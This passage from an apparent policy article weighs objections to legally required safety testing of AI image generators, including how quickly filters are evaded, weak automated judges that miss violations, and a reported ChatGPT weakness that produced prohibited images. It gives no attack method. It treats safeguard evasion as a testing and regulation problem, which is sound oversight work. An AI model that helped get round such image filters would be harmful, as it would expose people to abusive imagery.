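One objection to a legal requirement is that test results soon go out of date. A company can change its filters the day after a test, and attackers keep looking for new methods. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, called the companies' task "mountainous" and said that better protections often lead to new ways of evading them. Customers might therefore still trust a certificate that has become unreliable within months.

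There is also no agreed way to measure success, as Dmitrii Kharlapenko of White Circle has said of image generators, and this would become a practical problem if regulators set a pass mark. Suppose a regulator sends 300 prompts and passes a service if the judge finds no more than 3 prohibited pictures (1%). A service that produces prohibited pictures for 2% of such prompts would pass about 15% of the time even with a perfect judge. If the judge found only 8% of violations, as NudeNet did on DALL·E 3, the same service would almost always pass. A regulator would therefore have to set standards for the judge before setting one for the service.

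Reliable judging requires people to look at the pictures, which can distress them. Jim Nightingale, who found the ChatGPT weakness for Mindgard, said that some of the images left him "shaken, and in tears". Tests also cost money, and a testing requirement that OpenAI could easily afford might stop a small developer from releasing a model. Each authorised tester would hold a collection of working prompts that abusers would like to steal. Testing a hosted service also has no effect on someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

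Most of these objections apply more to a single pass-or-fail test than to independent testing. A regulator could instead require access for outside testers, repeat the tests after major updates, and publish each rate with the judge's precision and recall. It could limit the duty to services with many users, which would spare small developers but also exempt some of the services with the weakest safeguards. For child abuse material, it would first have to make the tests lawful.
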